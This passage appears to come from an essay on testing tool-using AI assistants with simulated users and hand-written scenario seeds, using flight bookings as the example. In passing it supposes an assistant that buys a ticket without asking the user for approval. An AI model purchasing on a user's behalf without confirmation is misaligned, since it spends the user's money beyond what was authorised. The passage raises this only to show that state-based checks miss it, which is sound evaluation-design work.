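A simulated user can supply some of what is missing. If the scenario contains a hidden travel date of December 14, a booking for December 12 leaves the database in the wrong state, and the check fails. But a person or a model had to write that information into the scenario. The check would also pass if the assistant guessed the date correctly. Confirmation is even harder to check, because the database looks the same whether the assistant asked for approval or just bought the ticket the user happened to want. Someone has to write a rule that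 inspects the conversation to detect the difference.

Running the tools is a better way to establish facts about the software than writing seeds, so a developer with working tools has little reason to write seeds about whether a currency code must be in lower case or which flight number a search returns. The few seeds worth writing by hand cover requests with a missing date, requests that no tool can fulfill, and purchases that need approval. The developer could instead write rules for handling these cases, but a judge will enforce only the rules that someone has thought to write.
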